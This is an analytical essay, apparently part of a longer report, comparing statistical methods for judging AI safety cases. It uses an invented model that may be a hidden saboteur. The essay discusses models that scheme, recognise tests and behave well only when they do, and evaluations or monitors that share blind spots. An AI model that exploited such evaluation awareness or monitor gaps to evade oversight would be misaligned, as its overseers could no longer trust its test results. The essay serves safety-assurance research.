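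With 0.99 for the test results and 0.6 for the step to deployment, the formula gives 0.79. Hafver and colleagues present this formula but warn against using it, because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it. They would instead reject any argument that still contains uncertainty and tell the developer to improve it. They had not yet tested the method on real cases.

### Doubts nobody has listed

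A perfect score means only that assessors have removed every doubt they thought of. An assessor who had never heard of evaluation awareness would leave test recognition, the most serious doubt, off the list. That omission would raise the model's count from 3|6 to 3|5 and Cohen's grade from 0|6 to 1|5.

Goodenough and colleagues reply that every safety case is open to revision when new information appears, and that their method only makes this explicit. That is true, and a Bayesian network that omitted evaluation awareness would have the same gap. A more practical response is to treat the incompleteness of the list as another doubt. Diemert and colleagues recommend that developers argue that experienced people searched systematically for doubts, and then report whatever doubt is left.

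Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit task is to find flaws in the safety case. The DeepMind review gives some evidence that this works. Six people, each working about one day a week for three months, found important concerns that the company's published case had not settled. One was that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. But finding flaws this way depends on experience of how systems fail, and nobody has much experience of AI models that sabotage their overseers. Removing many doubts is therefore less reassuring for an AI model than for a new keypad.

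### Weighing one risk against another

If any open doubt blocks acceptance, a far-fetched doubt has the same effect as a serious one. The method also does not account for the harm that waiting can cause. A hospital might reasonably use a diagnostic system with a known minor flaw if the alternative is no system.

Bloomfield and colleagues deal with this by letting developers accept a doubt as a residual risk, provided they explain why its likelihood and impact are tolerable. This is sensible, but it brings back the probability judgements that the method seemed to avoid. Small risks can also add up. If a developer accepts 20 doubts, each with an independent 1% chance of being justified, the chance that at least one is justified is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Someone therefore has to consider the accepted doubts together as well as individually.

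Barrett and colleagues also suggest investigating doubts in an order based on how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. Under this rule, developers would investigate the hidden aim and test recognition well before corrupted memory. The rule helps them spend their time well, but they can't use it to judge when the remaining doubts are small enough to justify release.

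### Who decides that a doubt is gone?

Each doubt on the list is either open or removed, even though the evidence against it comes in degrees. Suppose the grading model flags 98 of 100 planted unsafe acts. One assessor might count grader error as removed, while another might leave it open because of the two misses. Once an assessor marks the doubt as removed, a reader who sees only the score can't tell whether the evidence was thin or overwhelming. Reporting only the mean of a Beta distribution loses the same information.

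Choosing the grader's error rate in a Bayesian network requires a comparable judgement. A list has the advantage of showing where people disagree. If one assessor rates the model's risk as "low" and another as "moderate", they might discover that they differ only over whether the signal in Audit C reflects a hidden aim, and could then agree on how to find out.

The developer wants to release the model, so it should not be the only judge. The DNV criteria would require an independent party to verify the developer's evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) also proposes that the final decision-maker show that they understand the case. That person would have to explain the argument in their own words, raise plausible doubts about it, and record what they don't understand and whether the decision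 depends on it. Reviewers would check whether the case omits awkward facts or holds together only because somebody narrowed its scope. The researchers devised such tests for a hypothetical robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

Developers can also leave a doubt open and go ahead anyway. Google DeepMind listed several doubts about its own safety case and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The outside reviewers assumed that the company had accepted these doubts as residual risks. They found no estimate of how large the risks were and no explanation of why they were acceptable.

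## What each method says when evidence is missing

A developer who accepts a doubt without estimating its size leaves a gap in the evidence, and the five methods handle gaps differently. The table shows the result each method gives before anyone has tested the model, and the result it would give without Audit C.

| Method | No evidence | Suites A and B only | All three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
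| Bayesian network with the hidden cause | The prior, here 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | Belief 0, plausibility 1 | Belief 0.94, plausibility 1 | Belief 0.86, plausibility 0.92 |
| Subjective logic | (0, 0, 1) | (0.86, 0, 0.14) | (0.72, 0.17, 0.11) |
| Imprecise probabilities | 0 to 1 | 0.56 to 0.99 | 0.33 to 0.98 |
| Baconian count | 0 of *n* | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 |

The later figures for imprecise probabilities start from a prior interval of 0.2 to 0.9, because an interval of 0 to 1 would never narrow. The Baconian count includes only five doubts without the audit, because the audit's alarm raised the doubt about a hidden aim.

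Every method gives a more favorable result without the audit, which was the only unfavorable evidence. A developer could therefore improve its figures by skipping an audit that it expected to go badly. The uncommitted belief in Dempster–Shafer theory does little to reveal such an omission. It is about 0.06 with or without the audit, because it measures only the belief left unassigned after combining the sources that were consulted.

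The Bayesian network is more helpful here if it includes a node for the audit. Given the two passes, it gives a 47% chance of an alarm. An alarm would lower the probability of safety from 0.89 to 0.77, and a clean audit would raise it to 1, though only because the example assumes that the audit never misses an unsafe model. The assessor can therefore see how much the missing audit could change the probability of safety before deciding whether to do without it.

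### How many kinds of unsafe model?

The Bayesian prior of 0.5 came from giving "safe" and "unsafe" equal shares. If the assessor instead lists three kinds of unsafe model (open saboteurs, hidden saboteurs, and models that an outsider has tampered with), equal shares give "safe" a prior of only 0.25. If the three results are as likely under each kind of unsafe model as they were under "unsafe", the final probability of safety falls from 0.77 to 0.52 solely because the list changed.

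This is the partition problem. A Bayesian can reply that splitting "unsafe" into three kinds shouldn't change its total probability, so each kind should get a third of 0.5. This is coherent, but it assumes the 0.5, and someone who started with the longer list could defend 0.25 the same way.

Quantities that vary continuously have the same problem, even though they involve no list of cases. Two assumptions that both seem to express ignorance about a model's pass rate can give different answers. If every pass rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that the model's pass rate is at least 0.9 is 0.1. If every probability of passing ten tests in a row is equally likely, that chance is 0.65, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35.

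Belief functions and credal sets avoid the problem as long as nobody needs a single number. *Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2022) notes that a completely uninformative credal set gives every listed possibility a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) proves that a vacuous belief, one that rules nothing out, remains vacuous however the possibilities are grouped.

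Subjective logic starts out equally neutral, with (0, 0, 1), but the choice of list affects the base rate, which is used to convert an opinion into a probability. If the assessor divides the base rate equally among the possibilities, the projected probability is 0.5 with the short list and 0.25 with the long one. After all three results, the gap is much smaller, 0.77 against 0.75, because the base rate applies only to the remaining uncertainty of 0.11. Smets's equal division of uncommitted mass works the same way.

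### Total ignorance prevents learning

An assessor who starts with a probability interval from 0 to 1, which seems the most honest description of knowing nothing, can't learn from evidence. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of safety would raise a prior of one in a million to about one in 1,000. But the set also contains ever smaller priors, such as one in a trillion, so the lowest probability is still 0, and the highest was already 1. Any finite likelihood ratio leaves the interval unchanged, which philosophers call inertia.

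*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) uses an urn of unknown contents to show that evidence may rule out very few probability functions. Drawing a red ball rules out only the function that gave red no chance, and drawing red a hundred more times rules out no others.

The assessor therefore has to exclude some extreme priors, and how many are excluded greatly affects how strong the evidence must be. To raise the lowest probability of safety to 0.9, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 36 if the lowest prior is 0.2, but 891 if it is 0.01. In the network with the hidden cause, no number of passes on suites like A and B could provide a ratio above 10, so they could never raise the lowest probability from 0.01 to more than about 0.09.

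This is awkward for people who adopted credal sets because they wanted beliefs to reflect only the evidence. When the evidence rules out no priors, they can't learn unless they exclude some anyway, which goes beyond the evidence. Vallinder presses this objection in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. Walley regarded inertia as a natural consequence of starting with no information, while the philosopher Susanna Rinard denies that a completely imprecise set describes a possible state of mind. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) looks for a solution in requirements on the set as a whole. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise beliefs escapes inertia. The imprecise Dirichlet model is a practical example. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* (2024) defends Henry Kyburg's rival system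 of interval probabilities and finds that it avoids inertia in very broad circumstances.

Walley's answer seems good enough for a safety assessment. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework* (2022) states that complete ignorance "must be rare". An assessor who knows how a developer trained a model is not completely ignorant about it. But assessors should publish the priors they excluded, because these determine how much any later test can achieve.

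Gong and Meng prove that updating every prior by Bayes' rule leaves an interval of 0 to 1 unchanged, whereas Dempster's rule can narrow it. Under Dempster's rule, an assessor who starts with all the mass uncommitted and adds Suite A immediately has a belief of 0.8 in safety. The assessor still makes the commitment that a credal set requires in the prior, but makes it when judging that Suite A deserves 0.8.

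### Satellites that look safer when the data are worse

An ordinary prior allows learning, but it can also make poor data look like evidence of safety. The best-known example is in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017). When two satellites are about to pass each other, analysts estimate their relative position, allow for measurement error, and calculate the probability of a collision.

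In a simplified version, the satellites cross a flat plane and collide if the distance between them is less than their combined radius *R*. The measurement errors are normal with standard deviation σ in each direction, and every relative position is equally likely beforehand, which statisticians call a flat prior. If the best estimate is a direct hit, the probability of a collision is

1 − exp(−*R*² / 2σ²).

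| Measurement error σ | Probability of a collision | Probability of a safe pass |
|---|---|---|
| Half of *R* | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Equal to *R* | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Twice *R* | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Ten times *R* | 0.005 | 0.995 |

As the measurements get worse, the probability spreads over a wider area, and less of it falls inside the small circle where the satellites collide. The probabilities of collision and safety must sum to one, so the probability of safety rises. Analysts call this probability dilution. An operator who saw only the 0.995 probability of safety might think the satellites had been measured to be far apart.

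The false confidence theorem generalises the example to any method that spreads ordinary probability smoothly over an unknown quantity. Whatever the quantity's true value, there is some false claim to which the method will give at least 99% confidence at least 99 times in 100. The same holds for any other confidence level and frequency below 100%.

The proof uses a circle drawn around the true value. The claim that the value lies outside the circle is false, but if the circle is small enough, nearly all the probability falls outside it for nearly every set of data.

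The theorem shows only that such claims exist, and Martin (2016), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, concedes that some are trivial. But analysts generally don't know which claims are affected, and "the satellites will miss" turned out to be one of them. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, give another example, the ratio of two averages. The true ratio was 10, but even with 100 observations of each quantity, more than 80% of simulated datasets led to at least 95% confidence that the ratio was *not* between 6 and 14.

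Under Martin's proposed standard, validity, a method should give a false claim more than 95% confidence in at most 5% of datasets, and likewise for every other level. No method that produces ordinary probabilities can meet this standard for every claim. Certain belief functions can, because they may give little belief to both "safe" and "unsafe". But leaving belief uncommitted isn't enough by itself. *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Martin, Balch and Ferson, 2021) mentions one method with lower and upper probabilities that still produces false confidence.

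### What Bayesians say in reply

The most persuasive reply is that the flat prior is at fault. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, point out that spreading belief evenly over an infinite plane amounts to believing that the second object will pass infinitely far away. When the data are poor, the analyst falls back on that belief. They also see nothing paradoxical in dilution, because estimates behave this way when their data get noisier. Martin agrees that false confidence is not a concern when a genuine prior is available.

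Other critics think the low probability is correct. Commenters on *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argue that two satellites nobody knows anything about probably won't collide, because space is large. One commenter compares the proof to drawing a small circle around a bullet hole after the shot and complaining that nobody expected the bullet to land there.

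Some statisticians would keep a distribution but construct it differently. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, simulated satellites that would only just collide. The Bayesian probability of a miss rose as the data got noisier. Their alternative, a confidence distribution for the distance itself, gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only 5% of the time. Martin and his colleagues replied that this works for claims that the distance is above or below some value, but not for every claim. If the true distance is 2, a confidence distribution tends to support the false claim that it is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. They accept that satellite operators need only the first kind of claim, so the objection matters little for collisions.

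Analysts in NASA's collision programme keep the ordinary probability but interpret it cautiously. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman take a low probability to mean "safe" if the data are good, but "no conclusion" if they are poor. They compare the poor-data case to two cars parked somewhere in a large car park, which are probably not side by side, although nobody has checked.

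NASA nevertheless doesn't move a satellite when the analysis is inconclusive. Manoeuvres carry their own risks, and operators already accept a great deal of unseen risk because about 95% of potential collisions involve debris too small to track. Balch and colleagues propose instead manoeuvring whenever the regions of uncertainty around the two objects overlap, which guarantees a limit on the collision rate. In a trial on past data, their rule would have required 364 manoeuvres two days before closest approach, compared with 48 under the usual rule.

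### When an AI evaluation would resemble the satellite case

The safety claim in the invented example is a yes-or-no statement, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Uninformative tests leave the assessor's prior unchanged, whatever it is. If the prior for safety is 0.99, it will still be 0.99 after a worthless audit, and a reader may credit the audit for the high probability.

The parallel is closer when a model is dangerous only if several measured abilities are all high. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, shows that, roughly, false confidence affects the claim that a quantity lies outside a convex region (one without dents or holes). The collision circle is convex, and so is the set of models that have both the stealth and the situational awareness needed for severe harm. Google DeepMind's safety case defines the danger this way.

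Suppose a model is just above the dangerous threshold for each ability. An evaluator measures each ability with independent normal errors, uses flat priors, and calculates the probability that at least one ability is below its threshold.

| Abilities required for harm | Average calculated probability of safety | Evaluations that give more than 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 20% |
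| 4 | 0.94 | 65% |

The figures are as they should be with one ability, but with four, nearly two-thirds of evaluations would produce over 95% confidence in a false claim. For a model well above every threshold, precise tests would reveal the danger, but noisier tests would raise the calculated probability of safety towards the averages in the table.

The cause is again the prior. Flat, independent priors on two abilities give equal weight to the four combinations of "has it" and "lacks it". Three of those combinations count as safe, so the evaluator has in effect assumed a 0.75 probability of safety before seeing any evidence. A prior in which the abilities tend to rise together would reduce the effect. A claim about a single score, such as whether a model answers more than 25% of questions correctly, doesn't have this problem.

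NASA's reason for ignoring inconclusive cases doesn't apply to AI, because a satellite operator needs evidence of danger before acting, while a developer needs evidence of safety before releasing a model. For the developer, an inconclusive result is a reason to hold the model back or test it better. A developer could copy the cautious satellite rule and call the model safe only if the whole region of plausible scores avoids the dangerous combination, but this would delay many harmless models.

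### Possibilities nobody has listed

All the forms of ignorance described so far concern possibilities on the assessor's list. Mass on {safe, open saboteur} doesn't allow for a hidden saboteur, which the assessor never considered. An interval from 0 to 1 has the same limitation, and so does an opinion with an uncertainty of 1.

Smets's version of Dempster–Shafer theory leaves contradictory mass on the empty set instead of discarding it, which can sometimes indicate that the truth is missing from the list of hypotheses. Suppose the list is only "safe" and "open saboteur". Suites A and B together put 0.94 on "safe" and Audit C puts 0.6 on "open saboteur", so 0.56 ends up on the empty set. In the earlier calculation, where the list included "hidden saboteur", that same mass went to "hidden saboteur".

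But the signal appears only when sources disagree, and a false alarm in the audit would also produce it. If the assessor has only the two suites and a saboteur passes both, their results agree perfectly and the empty set receives no mass.

A Bayesian can reserve some probability for "unsafe in a way nobody has thought of". Suppose the assessor gives this 0.05, leaving 0.45 for the known kinds of unsafe model and 0.5 for "safe". The assessor must then estimate how likely a model of the unknown kind would be to produce the three results, which is hard without knowing what that kind is. If such a model is as likely as a safe one to produce them, the final probability of safety is 0.73. If it is certain to pass both suites and set off the audit, the probability is 0.66. Imprecise probabilities suit this case well, because the assessor can let the unknown likelihood range from 0 to 1 and report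 a probability of safety between 0.66 and 0.78.

Diemert and colleagues recommend adding an extra doubt, that the list of doubts is incomplete. On a Baconian list, this makes a perfect score impossible, which seems right. But the rank of this doubt matters a great deal under Cohen's system. It would hold the grade at zero forever if ranked first, and would affect only the last step if ranked last.

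The reserve of 0.05 was a guess, but developers could base it on experience. If two of a developer's last 20 evaluations had missed a serious kind of failure that was discovered later, the chance that the next evaluation would also miss one would be 3/22, or about 14%, under a uniform prior. Even that estimate would probably be too low, because some omissions may not have been discovered yet.

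## What each method does with conflicting evidence

In 1979, Lotfi Zadeh criticised Dempster's rule with what is now the best-known example of a problem with conflicting evidence. In his example, two doctors disagree about a patient. The version here keeps his numbers but replaces the patient with an AI model, which is exactly one of three things: aligned, scheming (it hides aims of its own) or incoherent (it has no steady aims and does damage by blundering).

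Testers who have watched the model's behaviour give "aligned" a mass of 0.99 and "incoherent" 0.01. Auditors who have examined its internals give "scheming" 0.99 and "incoherent" 0.01. Multiplying the masses gives four products:

| | Auditors: scheming, 0.99 | Auditors: incoherent, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers: aligned, 0.99** | 0.9801, contradictory | 0.0099, contradictory |
| **Testers: incoherent, 0.01** | 0.0099, contradictory | 0.0001 to incoherent |

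Dempster's rule discards the contradictory products, which add up to 0.9999, and rescales the remaining 0.0001 to 1. The result is certainty that the model is incoherent, although both teams thought this very unlikely.

If each team had given "incoherent" a mass of 0.4, or of one in a million, the answer would still be 1. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this insensitivity to the exact numbers as the hardest part to accept.

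### Is the rule at fault, or the inputs?

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. The testers put no mass on "scheming" and left none uncommitted, which treats scheming as impossible. The auditors did the same to "aligned". If both teams are completely reliable, incoherence is the only possibility left. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the masses are used as likelihoods, because it also multiplies, so a possibility that gets a zero stays at zero. Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, call this a limitation of both rules, which assume that all evidence is fully reliable.

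The defenders are right that the zeros cause the problem. Suppose each team moves 0.001 from its favoured possibility to the one it had excluded. "Aligned" and "scheming" then each get a product of 0.989 × 0.001, and after rescaling they have 0.48 each, with 0.05 for "incoherent". But if such a small change can move the result for "incoherent" from 1 to 0.05, the rule needs more exact inputs than any evaluator can supply.

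In 2005 R. Haenni argued that the modelling was at fault. *Zadeh Example*, which documents a piece of statistical software, rebuilds the case on that basis. Each doctor's list contains only the two diseases that the doctor considered, and the patient's actual disease has to match at least one doctor's diagnosis. Dempster's rule then gives 0.98 to the two favoured diagnoses together, which correspond to "aligned or scheming" in the AI version. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. A similar objection applies to the rebuilt version, since it gives a sensible answer only because the modeller has already decided that one doctor may be wrong.

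Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, blame the rule, using an example that doesn't depend on extreme conflict. In AI terms, suppose the testers give "aligned" 0.6 and "aligned or incoherent" 0.4. The auditors give some mass to "scheming" and divide the rest between "aligned or incoherent" and the full set of three. Dempster's rule returns the testers' masses unchanged, whether the auditors gave "scheming" 0.1 or 0.9. The conflicting mass, which the rule discards, is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so low conflict doesn't guarantee that the result takes everyone's evidence into account. Tchamova and Dezert think using the rule is very risky where safety is at stake.

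Discussing a close variant of this example, Xu and colleagues reply that one source has again ruled out a possibility, and that the other source's remaining mass does not favour any of the possibilities left. Tchamova and Dezert had already considered and rejected this defence. In their view, a source assigns a zero based only on partial knowledge, so other evidence should be able to revise it.

Both sides agree that a possibility shouldn't be ruled out permanently just because one team's evidence didn't point to it, but they disagree about whether the assessor should allow for this in the inputs or the rule should do it automatically. Dezert, Wang and Tchamova accept in *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory* that the theory works in some situations, but say that researchers still have to identify which. Behavioural tests can hardly exclude scheming, so it seems that an assessor who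 uses Dempster's rule should always leave some of the mass from those tests uncommitted.

Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter with an electronic circuit in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*. Two sub-circuits feed three lights, with currents set to match a version of the example that uses 0.9 and 0.1. With both sub-circuits switched on, the lights' shares of the current are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, as averaging predicts. But the circuit could hardly have produced any other result, because currents from two branches add up, so the experiment is no evidence about how to weigh two reports on a question that has one true answer.

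The dispute also affects Dempster–Shafer methods of calculating confidence in safety cases. Nešić and colleagues find the criticism convincing and warn that these methods can produce unrealistic figures when they combine many beliefs. One later method reduces the problem by allowing each argument at most two premises, but Nešić and colleagues doubt that real safety cases can keep to this limit.

### Other rules on the same numbers

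*Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) compares many of the proposed alternatives. The table shows the results of combining the testers' and auditors' evidence under several rules. The last column shows the results if both teams had instead assigned 0.99 to "aligned" and 0.01 to "incoherent".

| Rule | Aligned | Scheming | Incoherent | Mass left on larger sets | Aligned, if both teams agree |
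|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on "unknown" | 0.980 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.98 on "aligned or scheming", 0.02 on the other pairs | 0.980 |
| Averaging | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.990 |
| PCR5 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.9997 |
| Discount both by 10%, then Dempster | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 on "unknown" | 0.988 |

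Ron Yager's rule moves the contradictory mass to "unknown" instead of discarding it. The result still shows the disagreement, but the rule loses a lot of information. Both teams assigned 0.01 to "incoherent", and as Sentz and Ferson point out, the combined belief of 0.0001 is far below either estimate.

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule assigns each contradictory product to the two possibilities in dispute, so it keeps the useful finding that the model is almost certainly either aligned or scheming. When "safe" and "unsafe" are the only possibilities, the rule gives the same result as Yager's, because the disputed pair is the whole list. A stricter version takes the union of the sources' sets even where the sources agree. For Suites A and B, it gives a belief in safety of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, less than either suite gives alone. That caution makes sense if the assessor thinks only one of the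 sources is reliable but doesn't know which.

Averaging gives a balanced answer when reports conflict, but agreement between reports doesn't raise the result. Two teams at 0.99 average to 0.99, and so would 50 teams. PCR5, which Tchamova and Dezert prefer, takes the product of the masses on each pair of contradictory possibilities and divides it between those two possibilities in proportion to their masses. On the conflicting reports, this gives a result close to the average. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* observes the same of a related rule. Unlike averaging, PCR5 still gives a higher result when reports agree.

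Discounting followed by Dempster's rule also strengthens a conclusion when the teams agree. After the discount, each agreeing team gives "aligned" only 0.891, but together they give it 0.988. When the reports conflict, a discount of just 1% removes the absurd answer, reducing "incoherent" from 1 to about 0.015. The drawback is that the discount rates can decide the outcome. Equal discounts leave "aligned" and "scheming" tied, but if the assessor discounts the auditors by 20% and the testers by 10%, "aligned" gets 0.64 and "scheming" 0.28. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* also denies that discounting in advance can solve every problem with the rule.

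Some of these rules are not associative, so their results can depend on the order in which sources are combined. When Yager's rule is applied to the three sources in the invented example one at a time, belief in safety is 0.38 if Audit C comes last but 0.71 if Suite B does. Since evidence about a model can arrive over months, two honest assessors could reach different verdicts from the same evidence. Yager's remedy is to track the contradictory mass separately and move it to "unknown" only after combining all the sources, which gives 0.38 in any order. Averages need similar bookkeeping, because averaging a new result with an old average gives the new one too much weight.

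Toshiyuki Inagaki's rule has a setting that can be adjusted to give a belief in "incoherent" anywhere from 0.0001, as in Yager's rule, to 1, as in Dempster's. Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified procedure for choosing the setting. This is awkward when a developer uses the rule, because the developer could choose the setting after seeing the answer it gives.

### How the conflict shows in the safety verdict

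In the invented example, a reader who sees only the 0.86 belief in safety from Dempster's rule might assume that the sources broadly agreed. The assessor should also report the 0.56 of mass that the rule discarded as contradictory.

The discarded mass is only a rough measure of conflict. Two sources that both give "safe" 0.5 and "unsafe" 0.5 agree completely, yet combining them discards half the mass. In Tchamova and Dezert's example, the discarded mass was low even though one team's evidence had no effect. The measure is useful for raising questions, but a fixed pass mark would be hard to defend.

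| Method | Result for all three sources | Where the conflict shows |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | Safe 0.86, unsafe 0.08, unknown 0.06 | In the discarded 0.56, if somebody reports it |
| Yager's rule | Safe 0.38, unsafe 0.04, unknown 0.59 | In the large unknown share |
| Averaging the masses | Safe 0.50, unsafe 0.20, unknown 0.30 | In the split between safe and unsafe |
| Subjective logic | (0.72, 0.17, 0.11) | In having both belief and disbelief |
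| Bayesian network with a reliability node | Safe 0.77 | In a higher probability that the audit is faulty |
| Widened credal set | Safe 0.29 to 0.89 | In the width of the interval |
| Baconian list | Claim not yet supported | In a doubt that nobody has resolved |

Subjective logic counts conflicting observations like any others, so adding Audit C to the two suites lowers the uncertainty from 0.14 to 0.11. That is right for a failure rate, which we know better after seeing both successes and failures. For a single fact, such as whether this model is a saboteur, Jøsang's correction is more suitable because it raises the uncertainty. On Zadeh's numbers, cumulative fusion gives 0/0 because neither team admits any uncertainty. If both admit the same tiny amount, the result is close to the average of their opinions.

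A Bayesian network can include a node for whether Audit C works. Suppose that a working audit raises the alarm only for unsafe models, a faulty one raises it for every model, and the chance of a fault is 0.4. These assumptions reproduce the false alarm rate used earlier, so the probability of safety stays at 0.77. The network also estimates how likely each explanation of the conflict is. After two passes and an alarm, the probability that the audit is faulty rises from 0.40 to 0.86, and the probability that the model is unsafe and recognised the suites rises from 0.05 to 0.19. Both can be true at once. These estimates are more useful than a measure of conflict alone because they suggest what to check.

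The same calculation can also lead the assessor to discount correct warnings. If the assessor assumes that the fault would persist and carries the 0.86 forward to the next model, identical results would give that model a 0.88 probability of safety instead of 0.77, even though nobody had checked either alarm. An audit that was right both times would have lost most of its influence simply because its results conflicted with those of the tests.

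Imprecise probabilities let the assessor report a range instead of choosing a side. With a prior of 0.5, if either the suites or the audit might be worthless, but not both, the probability of safety could be anything from 0.29 (audit only) to 0.89 (suites only). In Zadeh's case, a credal set containing both teams' distributions and every mixture of them gives "aligned" and "scheming" ranges of 0 to 0.99, and "incoherent" a probability of exactly 0.01, the only value on which the teams agreed. But a reader can't tell from an interval alone whether it is wide because the evidence conflicts or because there is hardly any.

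On the Baconian list, the alarm still blocks acceptance, but the list can't express how strong the alarm was.

### Averaging, distrusting or investigating

Averaging works when sources can differ without any of them being wrong. If a model behaves well on 98% of coding tasks and 90% of email tasks, and users will give it equal numbers of each, the correct overall rate is 94%. Averaging also works for small random errors, as when two graders mark the same transcripts slightly differently. For a yes-or-no fact, averaging two reports amounts to assuming that exactly one is right and that each is equally likely to be. The resulting 0.495 may be a sensible figure for a bet, but it doesn't show how much the developer could learn by finding out which report is wrong.

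Lowering trust in a source makes sense when there is a reason other than the disagreement. The auditors might have raised false alarms on models known to be harmless, or the testers' grading model might have missed planted sabotage. Such a reason would count just as much if the source had agreed with everyone else. Pichon, Destercke and Burger propose a more formal approach, which compares assumptions about the sources by whether the combined result is consistent and how specific it is. On Zadeh's numbers, assuming that both teams are reliable produces an almost complete contradiction, and assuming that neither is reliable leaves no information. Assuming that at least one is reliable gives 0.98 to "aligned or scheming", which is probably as much as anyone could conclude without investigating further.

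In his 1976 book, Shafer suggested discounting strongly conflicting sources and averaging the results. He also allowed the assessor to drop a single source that disagreed with all the others. This is dangerous in AI safety because the outlier may be the only source able to detect concealment. In the invented example, Audit C is the outlier, and dropping it would remove the only evidence of a hidden saboteur.

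Some conflicts don't need resolving. Sentz and Ferson give the example of sensors that report different targets when the only task is to rank the targets by priority. Similarly, if one team is almost sure that a model is scheming and another is almost sure that it is incoherent, they disagree about what is wrong with the model but agree that nobody should release it. The disagreement matters later, when engineers have to decide what to fix.

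The calculation should stop when the decision depends on which source is right and somebody could realistically find out. Leaving out each side in turn is a simple way to check whether the decision depends on this. If a developer requires a 0.8 probability of safety, the two suites alone give 0.89, which would justify release, but all three sources together give 0.77, which would not. Measuring the audit's false alarm rate could settle whether to release: a rate of 10% would lower the probability of safety to 0.45, and a rate of 80% would raise it to 0.87. Choosing a different combination rule could also change the decision, but without giving the developer any new information about the model.

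## What each method does with evidence that is not independent

When results conflict, somebody usually asks which one is wrong. Agreement between Suites A and B doesn't prompt that question, even though the suites share a scenario generator and a grading model and could both be wrong for the same reason.

If Suite B only repeats Suite A's results, adding it shouldn't change the answer. Suite A and Audit C together give a belief in safety of 0.62 under Dempster's rule and a Bayesian probability of safety of 0.67. Counting Suite B as new evidence raises these to 0.86 and 0.87, so a developer who requires a 0.8 probability of safety would now release the model.

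### How AI evaluations come to share flaws

Models can recognise test suites with similar scenarios from similar clues. AISI improved its scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model during a test, to make its evaluations harder to recognise. Models could then no longer reliably tell real deployment data from deployment tasks run inside the scaffolding. But when asked, they could still tell alignment evaluations from ordinary use, because the tasks contained clues. Running two suites on different software would therefore not make them independent if the same generator produced the scenarios for both.

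Graders can be a shared weakness too. In its automated behavioural audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used two Claude models as investigators and judges, one of which was Mythos Preview itself. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of that part of the system card, reports no sign that the model favoured itself, since score trends were consistent whichever model investigated. That check could expose favouritism, but it would probably miss a blind spot that both Claude models share.

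Examining a model's internals doesn't always provide independent evidence either. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of the behavioural audit, and a judge model scored the findings, as cheema describes. If the audit's scenarios never gave the model a reason to misbehave, the review of its internals had the same gap.

Adding another organisation helps with some of these problems, but evaluation awareness is a property of the model, so it affects every evaluator. *where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that it has appeared in outside reviews of Claude Opus 4.6 by METR and Apollo. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

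Even incident records can share a flaw with the tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) notes that developers now commonly use a language model to monitor AI agents at work. If the same model also grades the tests, an act it misses in testing may go unrecorded in use too.

### Does evaluation awareness change behaviour?

In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its tests of models before release. In 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

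That figure can't go directly into the Bayesian network as the chance that an unsafe model recognises the suites, because a model that considers the possibility may dismiss it or behave the same way regardless. If unsafe models considered it 96% of the time and always behaved well when they did, they would pass both suites at least 96% of the time, and the two passes would have a joint likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.96, or 1.04. With the alarm from Audit C and a prior of 0.5, the probability of safety would then be at most 0.29, about the same as with the audit alone. If awareness had no effect on behaviour, the 96% would be no reason to change the original calculation.

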